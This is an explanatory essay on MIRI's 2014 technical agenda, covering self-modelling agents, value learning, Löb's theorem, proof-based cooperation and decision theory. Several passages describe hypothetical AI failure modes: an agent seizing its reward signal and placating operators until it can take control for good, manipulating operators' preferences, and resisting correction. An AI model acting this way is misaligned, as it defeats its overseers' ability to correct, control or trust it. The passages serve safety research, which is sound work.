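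This makes the research hard for outsiders to judge. They cannot go by the depth of the theorems, and a trivial idea also fits into three paragraphs. Soares admitted that the intuitions behind MIRI's choice of problems were very hard to pass on. He hoped those intuitions would become easier to judge as MIRI built up a record of solving problems or failing to solve them.

### Does theory have to come first?

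Soares and Fallenstein concede in the agenda that practice has often come before theory, but they argue that safety is a special case because mistakes there can kill people. In the first version, they call it "crucial that the theory come first" in such applications, while in the revision they say only that it is crucial for "certain theoretical insights" to come first. The revised claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open which insights people need in advance. Soares and Fallenstein also worried that the theory might never develop on its own, because people could build a superintelligent system out of poorly understood rules of thumb without knowing why it worked.

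In the discussion that followed the agenda's release, one reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. The reader thought safety and capability had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares replied that having a computer makes it much easier to write a chess program, but that Shannon's theoretical work was still great progress over what Poe knew. He agreed that a prototype of general intelligence would be immensely valuable, but none existed, and he thought it imprudent to neglect safety research until one did.

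Another reader pointed out that engineers building bridges and aircraft still needed experiments, even though they already knew the basic physics. Soares agreed that AI would need practical work both before and after the theory. But he doubted that the AI systems of 2014 were close enough to general intelligence for experiments on them to have much chance of being relevant later. This was a forecast about technology, and the chess example does not support it. If general AI grew out of existing machine learning, researchers could learn about its safety from existing systems and would have much less reason to put theory first.

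The disagreement continued on LessWrong, where Soares posted his 2015 essay under the username So8res as *MIRI's Approach* (So8res, 2015). The commenter jacob_cannell compared machine learning to computer graphics, where engineers combine many approximations and choose among them by experiment. He suggested testing safety the same way, on a population of childlike AIs long before any was superintelligent, and then propagating the safest designs. He also thought that unlimited computing power might make the problem harder, because it encourages researchers to extend the machine's model so far into the future that defining a good goal for the machine becomes almost impossible.

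Soares replied that he was not looking for exact solutions. He said the expert systems of the 1970s had relied on large collections of special-purpose rules until Pearl and others developed probabilistic models that replaced a whole class of them. He believed AI was still missing other tools of this kind. According to jacob_cannell, however, Pearl's models had quickly replaced or supplemented expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, while neural networks were now replacing them in most others.

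Kaj Sotala, another commenter, argued that a machine with limited computing power needs several models of the world, some more detailed than others, rather than a single true one. Because it has to switch between them, he thought the real problem was making sure that "carbon atom" refers to the same thing in each. He expected that anyone building general AI would have to solve this problem, probably by experiment, even if they had no interest in safety. If he was right, the diamond example fails one of MIRI's own tests, because ordinary AI research would solve the problem anyway.

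Soares asked his critics to imagine a programmer from the future explaining how her AI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected her to describe how to set up the system and to show, step by step, how it discovers something like general relativity. He asked jacob_cannell whether she might instead say she didn't know, because it was "just a big neural net" she had trained for a long time. Jacob_cannell answered that she would have neural networks and also know in some detail what their circuits were doing.

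By September 2016 Soares agreed with Open Philanthropy's advisers that the first smarter-than-human systems would probably be built without a strong, principled understanding of how they reasoned. He expected this to make alignment much harder than the advisers expected, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Ten years later the most capable AI systems are large neural networks, which were built without the kind of theory MIRI wanted. Their developers understand only part of what happens inside them, so Soares's concern about building systems that nobody fully understands still applies.

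## What problems did the 2014 agenda set?

The agenda that Soares and Fallenstein released on 23 December 2014 is eleven pages long without references and consists mainly of open problems. It lists fourteen technical problems and one philosophical problem under six topics, each with a longer supporting paper. The last of these papers, on value learning, came out on 29 January 2015, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). A week later MIRI (2015) added an annotated bibliography, in which Soares cautioned that these were by no means the only topics that mattered. According to the LessWrong thread *MIRI's technical agenda*, an early sign of outside interest came from the Future of Life Institute, which cited seven of the eight documents in the research priorities attached to its widely publicised open letter on AI.

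According to MIRI's version history, Soares and Fallenstein edited the agenda in June 2015 for an anthology, *The Technological Singularity*, and renamed it in July 2016 to distinguish it from the machine-learning agenda. The anthology appeared in May 2017.

The revision kept the same problems but took a more careful tone. The first version began with the claim that, "barring catastrophe", AI will clearly match or exceed human intelligence one day, while the revision said this would happen if progress continued unabated. In the first version, Soares and Fallenstein asked whether people and machines could share resources and answered "Likely not". They also blamed reluctance to start the work early on a bias, the fear of wasted effort. In the revision they dropped both remarks, admitted that the work might turn out to be irrelevant, and argued that making no preparations would be a larger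 risk.

Soares and Fallenstein organised the topics around three challenges:

| Challenge | Topic | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable design | Realistic world models | How can an agent learn about a world that contains it, and pursue goals there? |
| | Decision theory | Which available action is best, when the agent will in fact take only one? |
| | Logical uncertainty | How should an agent reason about facts that it has not had time to calculate? |
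| | Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a smarter successor whose actions it cannot predict? |
| Tolerance of error | Corrigibility | How can people build an agent that has no reason to resist correction? |
| Specification of values | Value learning | How can a machine learn what its operators want, and then pursue it? |

Reliable design has four topics because it was where Soares and Fallenstein found the most questions that people could already work on. They did not mean that it was the most important area. Soares later wrote that all the other precautions exist to prevent disaster, while value learning could make success possible.

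The topics depend on one another. An agent inside the world it is modelling cannot simulate that world in full, so it has to reason about consequences it has not calculated. Soares and Fallenstein therefore expected progress on both world models and decision theory to require a theory of logical uncertainty. Vingean reflection is an especially hard case of this reasoning, because the agent has to judge a mind more capable than its own. Value learning depends on world models, since whatever a machine learns to value has to correspond to something in its model. It also depends on corrigibility, because a machine that has only partly learned its goal may have reason to stop the learning process.

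### An agent inside its own world

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, looked for a way to score how well an agent would do in the real world. He began with Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which gives exact answers in a simpler setting. The possible environments are all the computer programs that print a sequence of bits. Before each bit, the agent A states a probability A_t that the bit will be 1. If M_t is the bit that program M actually prints, the agent's score against M is

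$$S_M(A)=\sum_t \big[M_t\log A_t+(1-M_t)\log(1-A_t)\big]$$

Scores are never above zero, and higher is better. With natural logarithms, an agent that gave 90% to a bit that turned out to be 1 loses about 0.11, while an agent that gave it 1% loses 4.6. The total score uses Solomonoff's weighting, where ℓ(M) is the length of program M in bits:

$$SI(A)=\sum_M 2^{-\ell(M)}\,S_M(A)$$

Solomonoff's method of prediction is the ideal solution to this problem. But the definition places the agent outside its world, as AIXI's formula does, and almost none of the programs in the sum contain the agent.

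Solomonoff's method also works only by being larger than the worlds it considers, and restricting it does not solve this problem. Suppose a limited version considers only programs that run for at most a million steps between observations. Running all of them takes more than a million steps per observation, so any world that contains this machine must also need more than a million steps. The machine has excluded all such worlds, so, as Soares pointed out, it would assign zero probability to its own existence.

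Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 measure of intelligence extends the same idea from prediction to action. The agent now sends actions to the environment and receives observations that include a numerical reward. If R_M(A) is the total reward that agent A collects in environment M, its intelligence is

$$LH(A)=\sum_M 2^{-\ell(M)}\,R_M(A)$$

where the sum covers environments whose total reward always lies between 0 and 1. AIXI is the ideal agent for this measure. If the measure described the real task, Soares wrote, building general intelligence would come down to approximating AIXI.

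He used a case he called the Heating Up game to show that it does not. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or take all ten by cracking the box open, which requires a very long calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Whether the agent can win ten prizes therefore depends on its hardware and on how much heat it gives off while thinking. The Legg–Hutter measure cannot represent this, because its environments respond only to the actions an agent sends out, so two agents that send the same action get the same reward no matter how much each one calculated.

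A reader of So8res's LessWrong post *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (2015) asked why the agent's observations could not include this information, for example through sensors that measure the heat of its hardware. Sensors would help the agent, but they would not fix the measure. The environment has to produce the sensor reading, and under the definition, it receives no information about how hard the agent has been calculating.

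Even if agent and world were separate, the measure would give high scores to agents that seize control of their reward signal, as AIXI would. Soares imagined an agent that receives rewards when its camera shows smiling faces. A sufficiently capable agent would put a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera and keep it there. If its operators punished such attempts, the agent would have reason to placate them until it could take control of the rewards permanently.

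*Naturalized induction* is the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains and runs it, which Solomonoff's definition leaves out. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein credited the problem to a 2013 LessWrong post by Rob Bensinger. Soares wanted a definition as exact as Solomonoff's but could not yet supply any of its parts. Nobody had defined precisely what it means for a world to contain a given algorithm. The set of possible worlds also had to include the real one, and he did not want to assume that current physics is correct, since the world had once looked Newtonian to scientists. It was also unclear whether an agent should score better for building new sensors or for making its surroundings easier to predict. Finally, someone would have to define which possible worlds count as simple.

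### Finding the diamond

A scoring rule for real agents also has to specify which outcomes are good. Soares used the goal of making diamond in this paper too, because it avoids most of the philosophical questions, and he scored an agent by adding up the diamond in its world over time. This is difficult because, as with the Jupiter-sized computer, nothing in the agent's model of the world is labelled "carbon". In this literature, an *ontology* is the set of things a description treats as basic. *Ontology identification* is the problem of finding the things a goal refers to in a model that may describe the world in quite different terms.

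The problem gets worse when the model improves. In *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), the programmers believe that atoms are basic, and they write a tool that finds carbon atoms in the machine's first model. Once the machine has a model built from smaller particles, the tool finds no carbon anywhere. Suppose the machine is 99.9% sure of its new theory, and D(a) is the amount of diamond that action a would produce if the old theory were true. The expected utility of the action is

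$$EU(a)=0.999\times 0+0.001\times D(a)$$

The first term is zero for every action, so the machine's choice depends entirely on the theory it considers almost certainly false. It would devote its efforts to the small chance that basic carbon atoms exist somewhere.

A good system would recognize that nuclei with six protons are the carbon atoms its programmers meant. Soares suggested that whenever the system found a better model, it could reconsider what its original examples were examples of. He thought this idea was promising but far from a formal proposal. It would probably require models with several levels of detail, since people rarely think about the objects around them atom by atom. Peter de Blanc had examined the problem for the institute in 2011, and Soares considered it still open.

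MIRI made some progress on related questions. In 2016 Fallenstein, Taylor and Jan Leike of the Future of Humanity Institute presented a result that MIRI described as the first general reduction of game theory to expected utility maximisation. The result is relevant to world models because players in a game have to predict others as complex as themselves. Logical induction, MIRI's 2016 method for assigning probabilities to facts that have not yet been calculated, provided part of what Soares had said was missing.

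Neither result defines naturalized induction, and the version of the agenda in the 2017 book still listed it and ontology identification as open problems. A later post, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, discusses reasoners whose hypotheses would describe physics, with observations produced by something like a logical inductor running on that physics. This is only a sketch, and it was unclear how hypotheses about abstract reasoning would fit in. *Embedded Agency* (2019) informally surveys the obstacles. An agent inside its world has to rely on models that fit within the world they describe, and reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can be modified and can work against each other. Four years after the agenda, researchers could describe the difficulties more fully but still had no definition comparable to Solomonoff's.

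### Why people cannot simply write down their goals

People's real goals are much harder to define than diamond. If someone tells a superintelligent machine to cure cancer, Soares wrote in *The Value Learning Problem*, nothing in the instruction rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people as test subjects. The machine might well understand that nobody wanted this and do it anyway, just as people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives. So the designers have to make the machine pursue what they intended as well as understand it.

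Soares examined two simple goals that other researchers had proposed. Jürgen Schmidhuber had suggested that a machine could acquire curiosity and a sense of beauty by seeking data with hidden regularities that it could quickly learn. Soares replied that such a machine could build devices that show it encrypted versions of very regular data and then reveal the key. Bill Hibbard had proposed training a system to recognise happy expressions and voices, then building a machine to produce as many of them as possible. That machine would make huge numbers of cheap mechanical figures that look happy. Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw.

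Hibbard's goal fails because it counts happy-looking figures regardless of their size or whether they matter morally. With a tonne of material, the machine could make 14 figures of 70 kilograms each or a million figures of one gram each. It makes the tiny ones because only the number counts. Soares quoted Stuart Russell's observation that a system optimising only some of the relevant variables will often push the others to extreme values.

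Banning each bad solution does not remove the problem, because the machine would still search for the highest count. If the programmers require real humans, it could drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it could stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains. Soares relied here on Yudkowsky's thesis that human values have many parts and that getting one part wrong could destroy nearly all the value of an outcome. He did not defend this thesis in the paper, though his conclusion depends on it. How hard the machine searches also matters, and in a footnote Soares called it a promising idea to build systems that do not push so hard towards any one goal.

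### What labelled examples leave open

Programmers can use labelled pictures to train a system to recognise a cat in a video, even though nobody can write an explicit rule for doing so. Soares asked whether a machine could learn values the same way, from outcomes that people had labelled good or bad.

His main worry was that the same examples fit many different rules. He retold a machine-learning parable in which researchers train a program to spot tanks hidden among trees. The program does very well on photographs held back from training but badly on new ones. The researchers had photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy one, so the program had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Similarly, if every happy figure in the examples is a real person, the examples do not show whether a mechanical imitation would be just as good. Testing may miss the mistake,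 because people who overlook something when choosing the training examples will probably overlook it in the tests too.

Soares therefore wanted a machine that notices which features its examples don't cover and asks its operators about them. This is the problem of *ambiguity identification*. There are a huge number of such features, so a machine might spend weeks asking about wind patterns and altitude, and the programmers might lose interest before it asked whether happy people need brains. He suggested studying how people learn concepts from only a few examples.

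A machine with a good model of its operators could answer many of these questions itself. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, a machine watches someone act and infers what reward they are pursuing. Soares objected that the existing versions defined the reward in terms of observations. Suppose a man asks a machine to hide a friend who is in danger. The machine could abandon the friend somewhere unsafe, spend the savings on improving the man's life, and report that the friend is safe. A reward based only on what the man observes would rank this above actually hiding the friend.

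A machine that models its operators may also find it easier to change their preferences than to satisfy them. Its designers cannot forbid it to influence people, since every question it asks has some influence. The risk is greater if the designers want it to work out what people would want after more thought. A powerful search for persuasive moral arguments might find some that are invalid but that almost anyone would accept. If the machine asked its operators whether such an argument was valid, their answer would be useless. Soares left this problem largely to philosophy, along with the question of whose interests the machine should serve.

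*The Value Learning Problem* contains no theorem or experiment, and its LessWrong announcement, which has the same title, describes it as "some early thoughts". The first technical progress came soon afterwards on a narrower problem, which is that an agent still learning its values already has some, and these may give it a reason to manipulate what it learns next. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) reported a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to different utility functions, but noted that this class might be too restrictive. Ambiguity identification became the first of eight topics in MIRI's second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor and colleagues, 2016).

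Researchers have continued to work on how an AI could learn human values. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the aim of defining the behaviour people would want from an AI, even by an impractical method that needs infinite computing power or unlimited questions to a human. MIRI had likewise tried to define intelligence without requiring a practical method. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, addressed the problem of limited examples. People care about far more than their actions can show, so a machine has to predict the rest of their values from a small sample. He argued that this is possible because human values have a rational structure, which would let a machine infer some values from others as well as from behaviour.

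## How can an agent prove things about its copies and successors?

A machine that has learned the right goal must also keep it when it rewrites its own code or builds a successor. The agenda uses the term Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for reasoning about a successor one cannot predict. *Vingean reflection*, an online introduction to the idea, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make against Garry Kasparov, but they were justified in believing it was trying to win because they knew how it searched the game tree. In *Vingean Reflection*, a supporting paper that MIRI released in January 2015, Fallenstein and Soares looked for a similarly reliable way for an agent to reason about its own future versions.

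MIRI began with agents that act only on formal proof. In the online discussion *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, a critic suggested requiring a proof of safety for every modification. The only drawback he saw, a small one, was that some safe modifications have no proof. Someone replied that MIRI's work starts from this obvious strategy but runs into a different problem, which is what a program has to prove about its successor's proofs.

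### Löb's theorem

Let T be Peano arithmetic or any stronger theory whose axioms a computer can list. Write □P for the statement "T proves P", and T ⊢ P for the fact that T does prove it. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that

$$\text{if}\quad T\vdash(\Box P\rightarrow P),\quad\text{then}\quad T\vdash P.$$

T can prove "if P has a proof in T, then P is true" only when it can already prove P (Halbach 2026, lecture slides). This is surprising, because anyone who relies on T takes the implication for granted for every P. Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which P is 0 = 1, since the implication is then equivalent to T being consistent.

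The proof uses a sentence C that refers to its own provability, so that T proves C ↔ (□C → P). If T proves C, then it proves □C → P. It also proves □C, because any proof that exists can be verified in T, and so it proves P. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves □C → □P. If T also proves □P → P, then it proves □C → P, which is equivalent to C. T therefore proves C, and hence □C and P.

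### The file that must survive

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes an operating system that can replace itself with an updated version but must never overwrite a certain file. In a simple safe design, the replacement mechanism never changes. The system installs an update only if it has a proof that the update never overwrites the file, and the update contains the same mechanism and proof checker. The designers then have to establish only once, from outside, that the checker accepts only valid proofs in the theory T and that whatever T proves is true.

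A system that improves itself may need to improve this mechanism too. So suppose it accepts any update that comes with a proof that the whole update, including the replacement mechanism, is safe. Let Safe(v) mean that neither version v nor any version descended from it ever overwrites the file. The current version, v₀, is deciding whether to install v₁. Version v₁ follows the same rule, so it installs a version w only if T proves Safe(w).

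To approve v₁, v₀ needs a proof of Safe(v₁). It can check that v₁'s own code does not touch the file. It must also rule out that v₁ will install something dangerous, and it cannot examine every possible w in advance. All it knows about w is that T proves Safe(w). It therefore needs

$$\Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(w)\rightarrow\mathrm{Safe}(w)\qquad\text{for every } w,$$

and by Löb's theorem T proves this for a given w only if it already proves Safe(w). Consider a w that overwrites the file as soon as it starts. T can prove that this w is unsafe, so the implication amounts to the claim that T never proves the opposite. That would make T consistent, which T cannot prove. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle. By this reasoning v₀ cannot approve even an exact copy of itself.

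One way around the obstacle is a descending chain of theories. The construction starts with a theory T₀, and each later theory adds to the one before it the assumption that whatever the earlier theory proves is true. A version that uses T₁₀₀ can then approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. After a hundred replacements the chain ends. Each successor also uses a weaker theory than its predecessor, although the point was to let a machine build better versions of itself.

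*Parametric polymorphism* lets every version use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol t for an unspecified whole number, which works as a countdown. If a version knows that its theory proves a statement about t, it may conclude the same statement about t − 1. Each version proves that its successor is safe for t replacements. The countdown never runs out because t could be any number.

The drawback is that every conclusion taken from another proof is one step weaker than the original. The file is still safe, because safety for every t covers any finite number of replacements. But the designers must be able to restate the goal as a countdown, and an agent cannot use its own earlier theorems at full strength. People outside the system must also still assume something stronger than the theory inside it.

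### A working version in a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a variant called *model polymorphism* in HOL4, a theorem prover for higher-order logic (HOL), which allows general statements about properties and functions as well as about individual objects. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein worried that people who studied only the mathematics would misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay.

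The implementation uses two copies of the logic. Fallenstein and Kumar define *inner HOL* inside the theorem prover and use *outer HOL* to reason about it. Kumar and others had already proved that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of it, meaning every interpretation that makes its axioms true. This did not guarantee that the corresponding statement in outer HOL is true, because the symbol for the next number, for example, might mean something else in the model.

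To close the gap, Fallenstein and Kumar wrote an algorithm that takes a statement φ, builds a model in which the inner symbols mean the same as the outer ones, and produces a proof that the meanings match. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in this model, so φ also holds in outer HOL.

By Gödel's theorem, a result like this needs an assumption that goes beyond HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that a *strongly inaccessible cardinal* exists. This is an uncountable size of infinity that cannot be reached from smaller sets, either by taking all the subsets of one or by combining fewer than that many of them. The usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot prove that such a cardinal exists. This assumption let them construct a universe of sets in which to interpret inner HOL.

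This basic result supports only one replacement, because the inner proof cannot make the same assumption about large cardinals. More of these cardinals allow more replacements. Let L(t) state, roughly, that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last, and let Safe(t, v) mean that version v and any updates it permits are safe for t replacements. The system installs v only with a proof that L(t) implies Safe(t, v) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar then prove

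$$\Box\big[\forall t\,(L(t)\rightarrow\mathrm{Safe}(t,v))\big]\;\rightarrow\;\forall t\,(L(t+1)\rightarrow\mathrm{Safe}(t,v)).$$

The conclusion needs one more large cardinal than the inner proof did. But if every v that the current version v₀ could install is safe for t replacements, then v₀ is safe for t + 1, because installing v is itself a replacement. So L(t + 1) implies Safe(t + 1, v₀), and v₀ meets the condition it sets for its successors. The remaining case, Safe(0, v₀), concerns only v₀'s own behaviour, which the designers verify directly.

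Someone must still assume L(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar show that a *Mahlo cardinal*, a much larger infinity with many strongly inaccessible cardinals below it, would be enough. They note that set theorists fairly often assume one exists.

Fallenstein and Kumar did not build the self-replacing system, and their software does not find proofs that particular updates are safe. MIRI reported that the next goal was to develop toy agents that reason this way inside HOL. But the work revealed difficulties that were not obvious from the theory. The most important came from a feature of HOL that lets one definition apply to many types of object.

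Another theorem prover, Milawa, already let users replace its entire proof checker if they proved that the new checker would accept only proofs of statements the old one could also prove. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested that with their method a new checker could prove more than the old one, as long as everything it proved was true. Open Philanthropy later commissioned outside reviews of the paper.

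### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem also has a constructive use in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single round two rational players should apparently defect and get 1 each. This changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code.

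The simplest cooperative program in Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) is IsMeBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies each get a payoff of 2, but if a programmer adds even a comment to one of them, they defect. Simulation does not help, because if each program runs the other to see what it will do, neither finishes.

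Bárász and colleagues found a more robust method at MIRI's April 2013 workshop and published it as *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection at first seem equally possible, because each copy's choice depends on the other's.

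*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a paper on agents that act by reading each other's programs, explains why two copies of FairBot cooperate. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If P has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P true. T can prove this from the code, so T proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, T proves P, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

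FairBot, unlike IsMeBot, can cooperate with a program that is not identical to it. Suppose two programmers write different programs that follow FairBot's rule. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates, and B the statement that the second does. T proves A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. If "A and B" has a proof, then so do A and B separately, so both programs cooperate. T can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves "A and B".

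Replacing one FairBot with a program that always defects would lower that player's payoff from 2 to 1. As long as T proves only true statements, the other FairBot would find no proof that its opponent cooperates, so it would defect too. Against a program that always cooperates, however, FairBot cooperates and gets 2, when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Bárász and colleagues also described PrudentBot, which defects against such a program and still cooperates with FairBot.

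Because a real computer cannot search through infinitely many proofs, Critch considered programs that stop searching once proofs exceed a fixed length. The argument might then fail, because the proof guaranteed by Löb's theorem could be longer than the limit. Critch proved a version of the theorem for limited resources, in which the length of the required proof grows more slowly than the limit. Once the limit is large enough, the proof fits and the two programs cooperate. These programs can run on a finite machine, though they still need full access to each other's code and enough time to search.

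An agent might use the same trick to trust its successors. *a simple model of the loebstacle*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a chain of agents that each decide whether to continue. Löb's theorem lets them prove that later agents will continue, provided that continuing is the first option each agent considers. If an agent considers another action first, self-trust generally fails, because such agents reason badly about actions they will not take. The post concludes that circular arguments of this kind are not a robust basis for Vingean reflection.

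### Agents that predict agents as powerful as themselves

Programs that must predict each other run into self-reference even when nobody asks for a proof. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano addressed this in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An oracle, in the theory of computation, is an imaginary device that answers questions a program might be unable to settle by itself. A reflective oracle O answers questions about the probable output of programs that can themselves consult O. The question (M, x, p) asks whether program M, given input x, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The answers must satisfy

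$$\Pr[M^O(x)=1]>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,x,p)=1,$$
$$\Pr[M^O(x)=0]>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,x,p)=0,$$

where Mᴼ is M with access to the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, or at random.

The oracle avoids the paradox by randomizing its answer. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives the example of a program that asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then does the opposite of the answer. Suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability q, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below ½, the program is more likely to output 1, so the oracle must always answer 1, which contradicts q being below ½. Assuming q is above ½ leads to a similar contradiction. But q = ½ is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, which leaves the oracle free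 to randomize.

Reflective oracles exist, but no program can compute one exactly. Leike and colleagues showed that a program can give answers that converge to those of a reflective oracle, though nobody can tell at any point how close they are. The program builds a table of approximate answers to the first few questions and checks it for contradictions by running the programs the questions are about for a limited number of steps. It then extends the table, backtracking whenever no consistent extension exists.

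Leike and colleagues applied this to an old problem in game theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game will come close to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The proof assumes that each player acts optimally given their beliefs, and that these beliefs contain what Kalai and Lehrer called a *grain of truth*, meaning they give some probability to what the others actually do. The second condition is hard to meet because the optimal response to a set of strategies usually falls outside the set.

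In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, a set might contain all the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response to beliefs about these strategies is also in the set. But if tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the best response is no longer in the set.

The solution was to take the set of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. This set includes every ordinary computable strategy. It also includes the optimal responses to beliefs about the set, because the oracle can make the comparison that an optimal choice requires. Suppose an agent has two actions, α and β, whose values V(α) and V(β) lie between 0 and 1. It constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

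$$\frac{V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this is more than ½. If α is worth 0.8 and β 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes α. If the two values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal.

Unlike AIXI, these agents can assign positive probability to worlds that contain equally capable agents, but each still acts on its world from outside, as AIXI does.

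The agents also do not always learn to play well when they do not know the game. In one example, two players each show heads or tails on a coin. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the second wins a third of the time but would win two thirds of the time by always showing tails. Both players start with a strong belief that they will lose all future reward if they depart from their habits, so they never try anything else and never learn to play better.

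Leike and colleagues avoided this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes the agents explore, and their play comes close to an equilibrium in any computable game. Leike and colleagues called their solution "purely theoretical" but thought it might lead to practical methods.

An extended version, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, appeared in August 2025. The original defined the oracles for programs that output only 0s and 1s, while the new version allows larger sets of symbols and separate types for actions and observations. It also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour, which answers a question other researchers raised in 2023.

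### Does probability remove the obstacle?

Löb's theorem concerns provability, but realistic agents rarely have proofs. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. Its proof relies on combining proved statements to prove further ones. An agent that accepts anything it considers at least 99% likely may accept both C and "if C, then P", but their combined uncertainty can leave P only 98% likely, which is too low to accept, so the proof fails. If AI systems will reason this way, the obstacle may affect only a kind of agent that nobody intends to build.

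Soares and Fallenstein anticipated a form of this objection in the agenda. They accepted that most of an agent's reasoning would be uncertain, but expected it to need extremely high confidence before making a dangerous change to itself. People often use formal logic when they want very high reliability, as in autopilot software, so Soares and Fallenstein considered proof a good place to start. An agent that makes a billion changes to itself would indeed need such confidence, because keeping the total risk to 1% allows a risk of only about one in 100 billion per change. This supports careful verification, but it does not show that an agent reasoning by probability would meet a difficulty like Löb's.

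Armstrong's observation removes a reason to expect failure, but he did not show that any probabilistic agent would trust its successors. More than a decade later, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketched some first results for agents that maximise expected utility in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They say that a property *tiles* if an agent with that property has no motive to change it over time.

Their first theorem is about an agent that chooses its entire policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its payoff depends only on how it behaves, not on how it is built. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because an agent that has settled everything in advance avoids the original problem, which was how to trust a later version whose choices it cannot predict.

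Their second theorem, about an agent that makes one decision at a time, also assumes that the agent's separate decisions never work against each other. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it comes close to presupposing the trust they wanted to explain. They then tried narrower assumptions, for example that each modification changes only one decision and cannot force further modifications.

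## What should an agent do when others can predict its choice?

An agent deciding whether to modify itself has to compare what would happen if it did with what would happen if it didn't. In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that the usual rule, to take the action with the best expected result, leaves part of this comparison undefined. A program whose code and inputs fully determine what it does will take exactly one action. To judge the others, it needs a description of a logically impossible world, in which the same code, given the same inputs, produces a different output.

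The gap is visible in the formula for expected utility if we write it more carefully than before:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o}P(a\hookrightarrow o)\,U(o)$$

Here a ↪ o means "if the agent took action a, the outcome would be o". In everyday decisions, such as whether to take an umbrella, every reading of the arrow gives the same answer, because the rain does not depend in any way on what you choose. The readings give different answers when someone else can predict the choice, or makes the same choice by the same method.

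The agenda's example is a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The two programs cannot affect each other physically, but they always choose the same action. The payoffs are the same as in FairBot's games. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0, while both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. Suppose each program treats the other's action as a fixed unknown and gives probability p to its cooperating. Then cooperating is worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting looks better for every p, so both programs defect and get 1. This calculation includes cases in which one copy cooperates and the other defects, which cannot happen.

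A better comparison would change both programs' actions together. A *logical counterfactual* describes what else would be different if an algorithm produced an output that it does not actually produce. An exact copy would obviously produce the same new output. Soares and Fallenstein asked what else should count as a copy, such as the same algorithm written in another programming language, or an opponent that does the same thing only 98% of the time. FairBot and similar programs cooperate by finding proofs about each other's code, but this does not answer the question in general.

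### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have argued about a similar case since Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in box B only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. She has already made her prediction and left.

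*Evidential decision theory* reads the arrow as ordinary conditional probability. The agent asks how likely each outcome would be if it learned that it had taken the action. If the agent takes only box B, the box is 99% likely to be full, and if it takes both, box B is 1% likely to be full:

$$\text{one box: }0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000=990{,}000$$
$$\text{both boxes: }0.01\times 1{,}001{,}000+0.99\times 1{,}000=11{,}000$$

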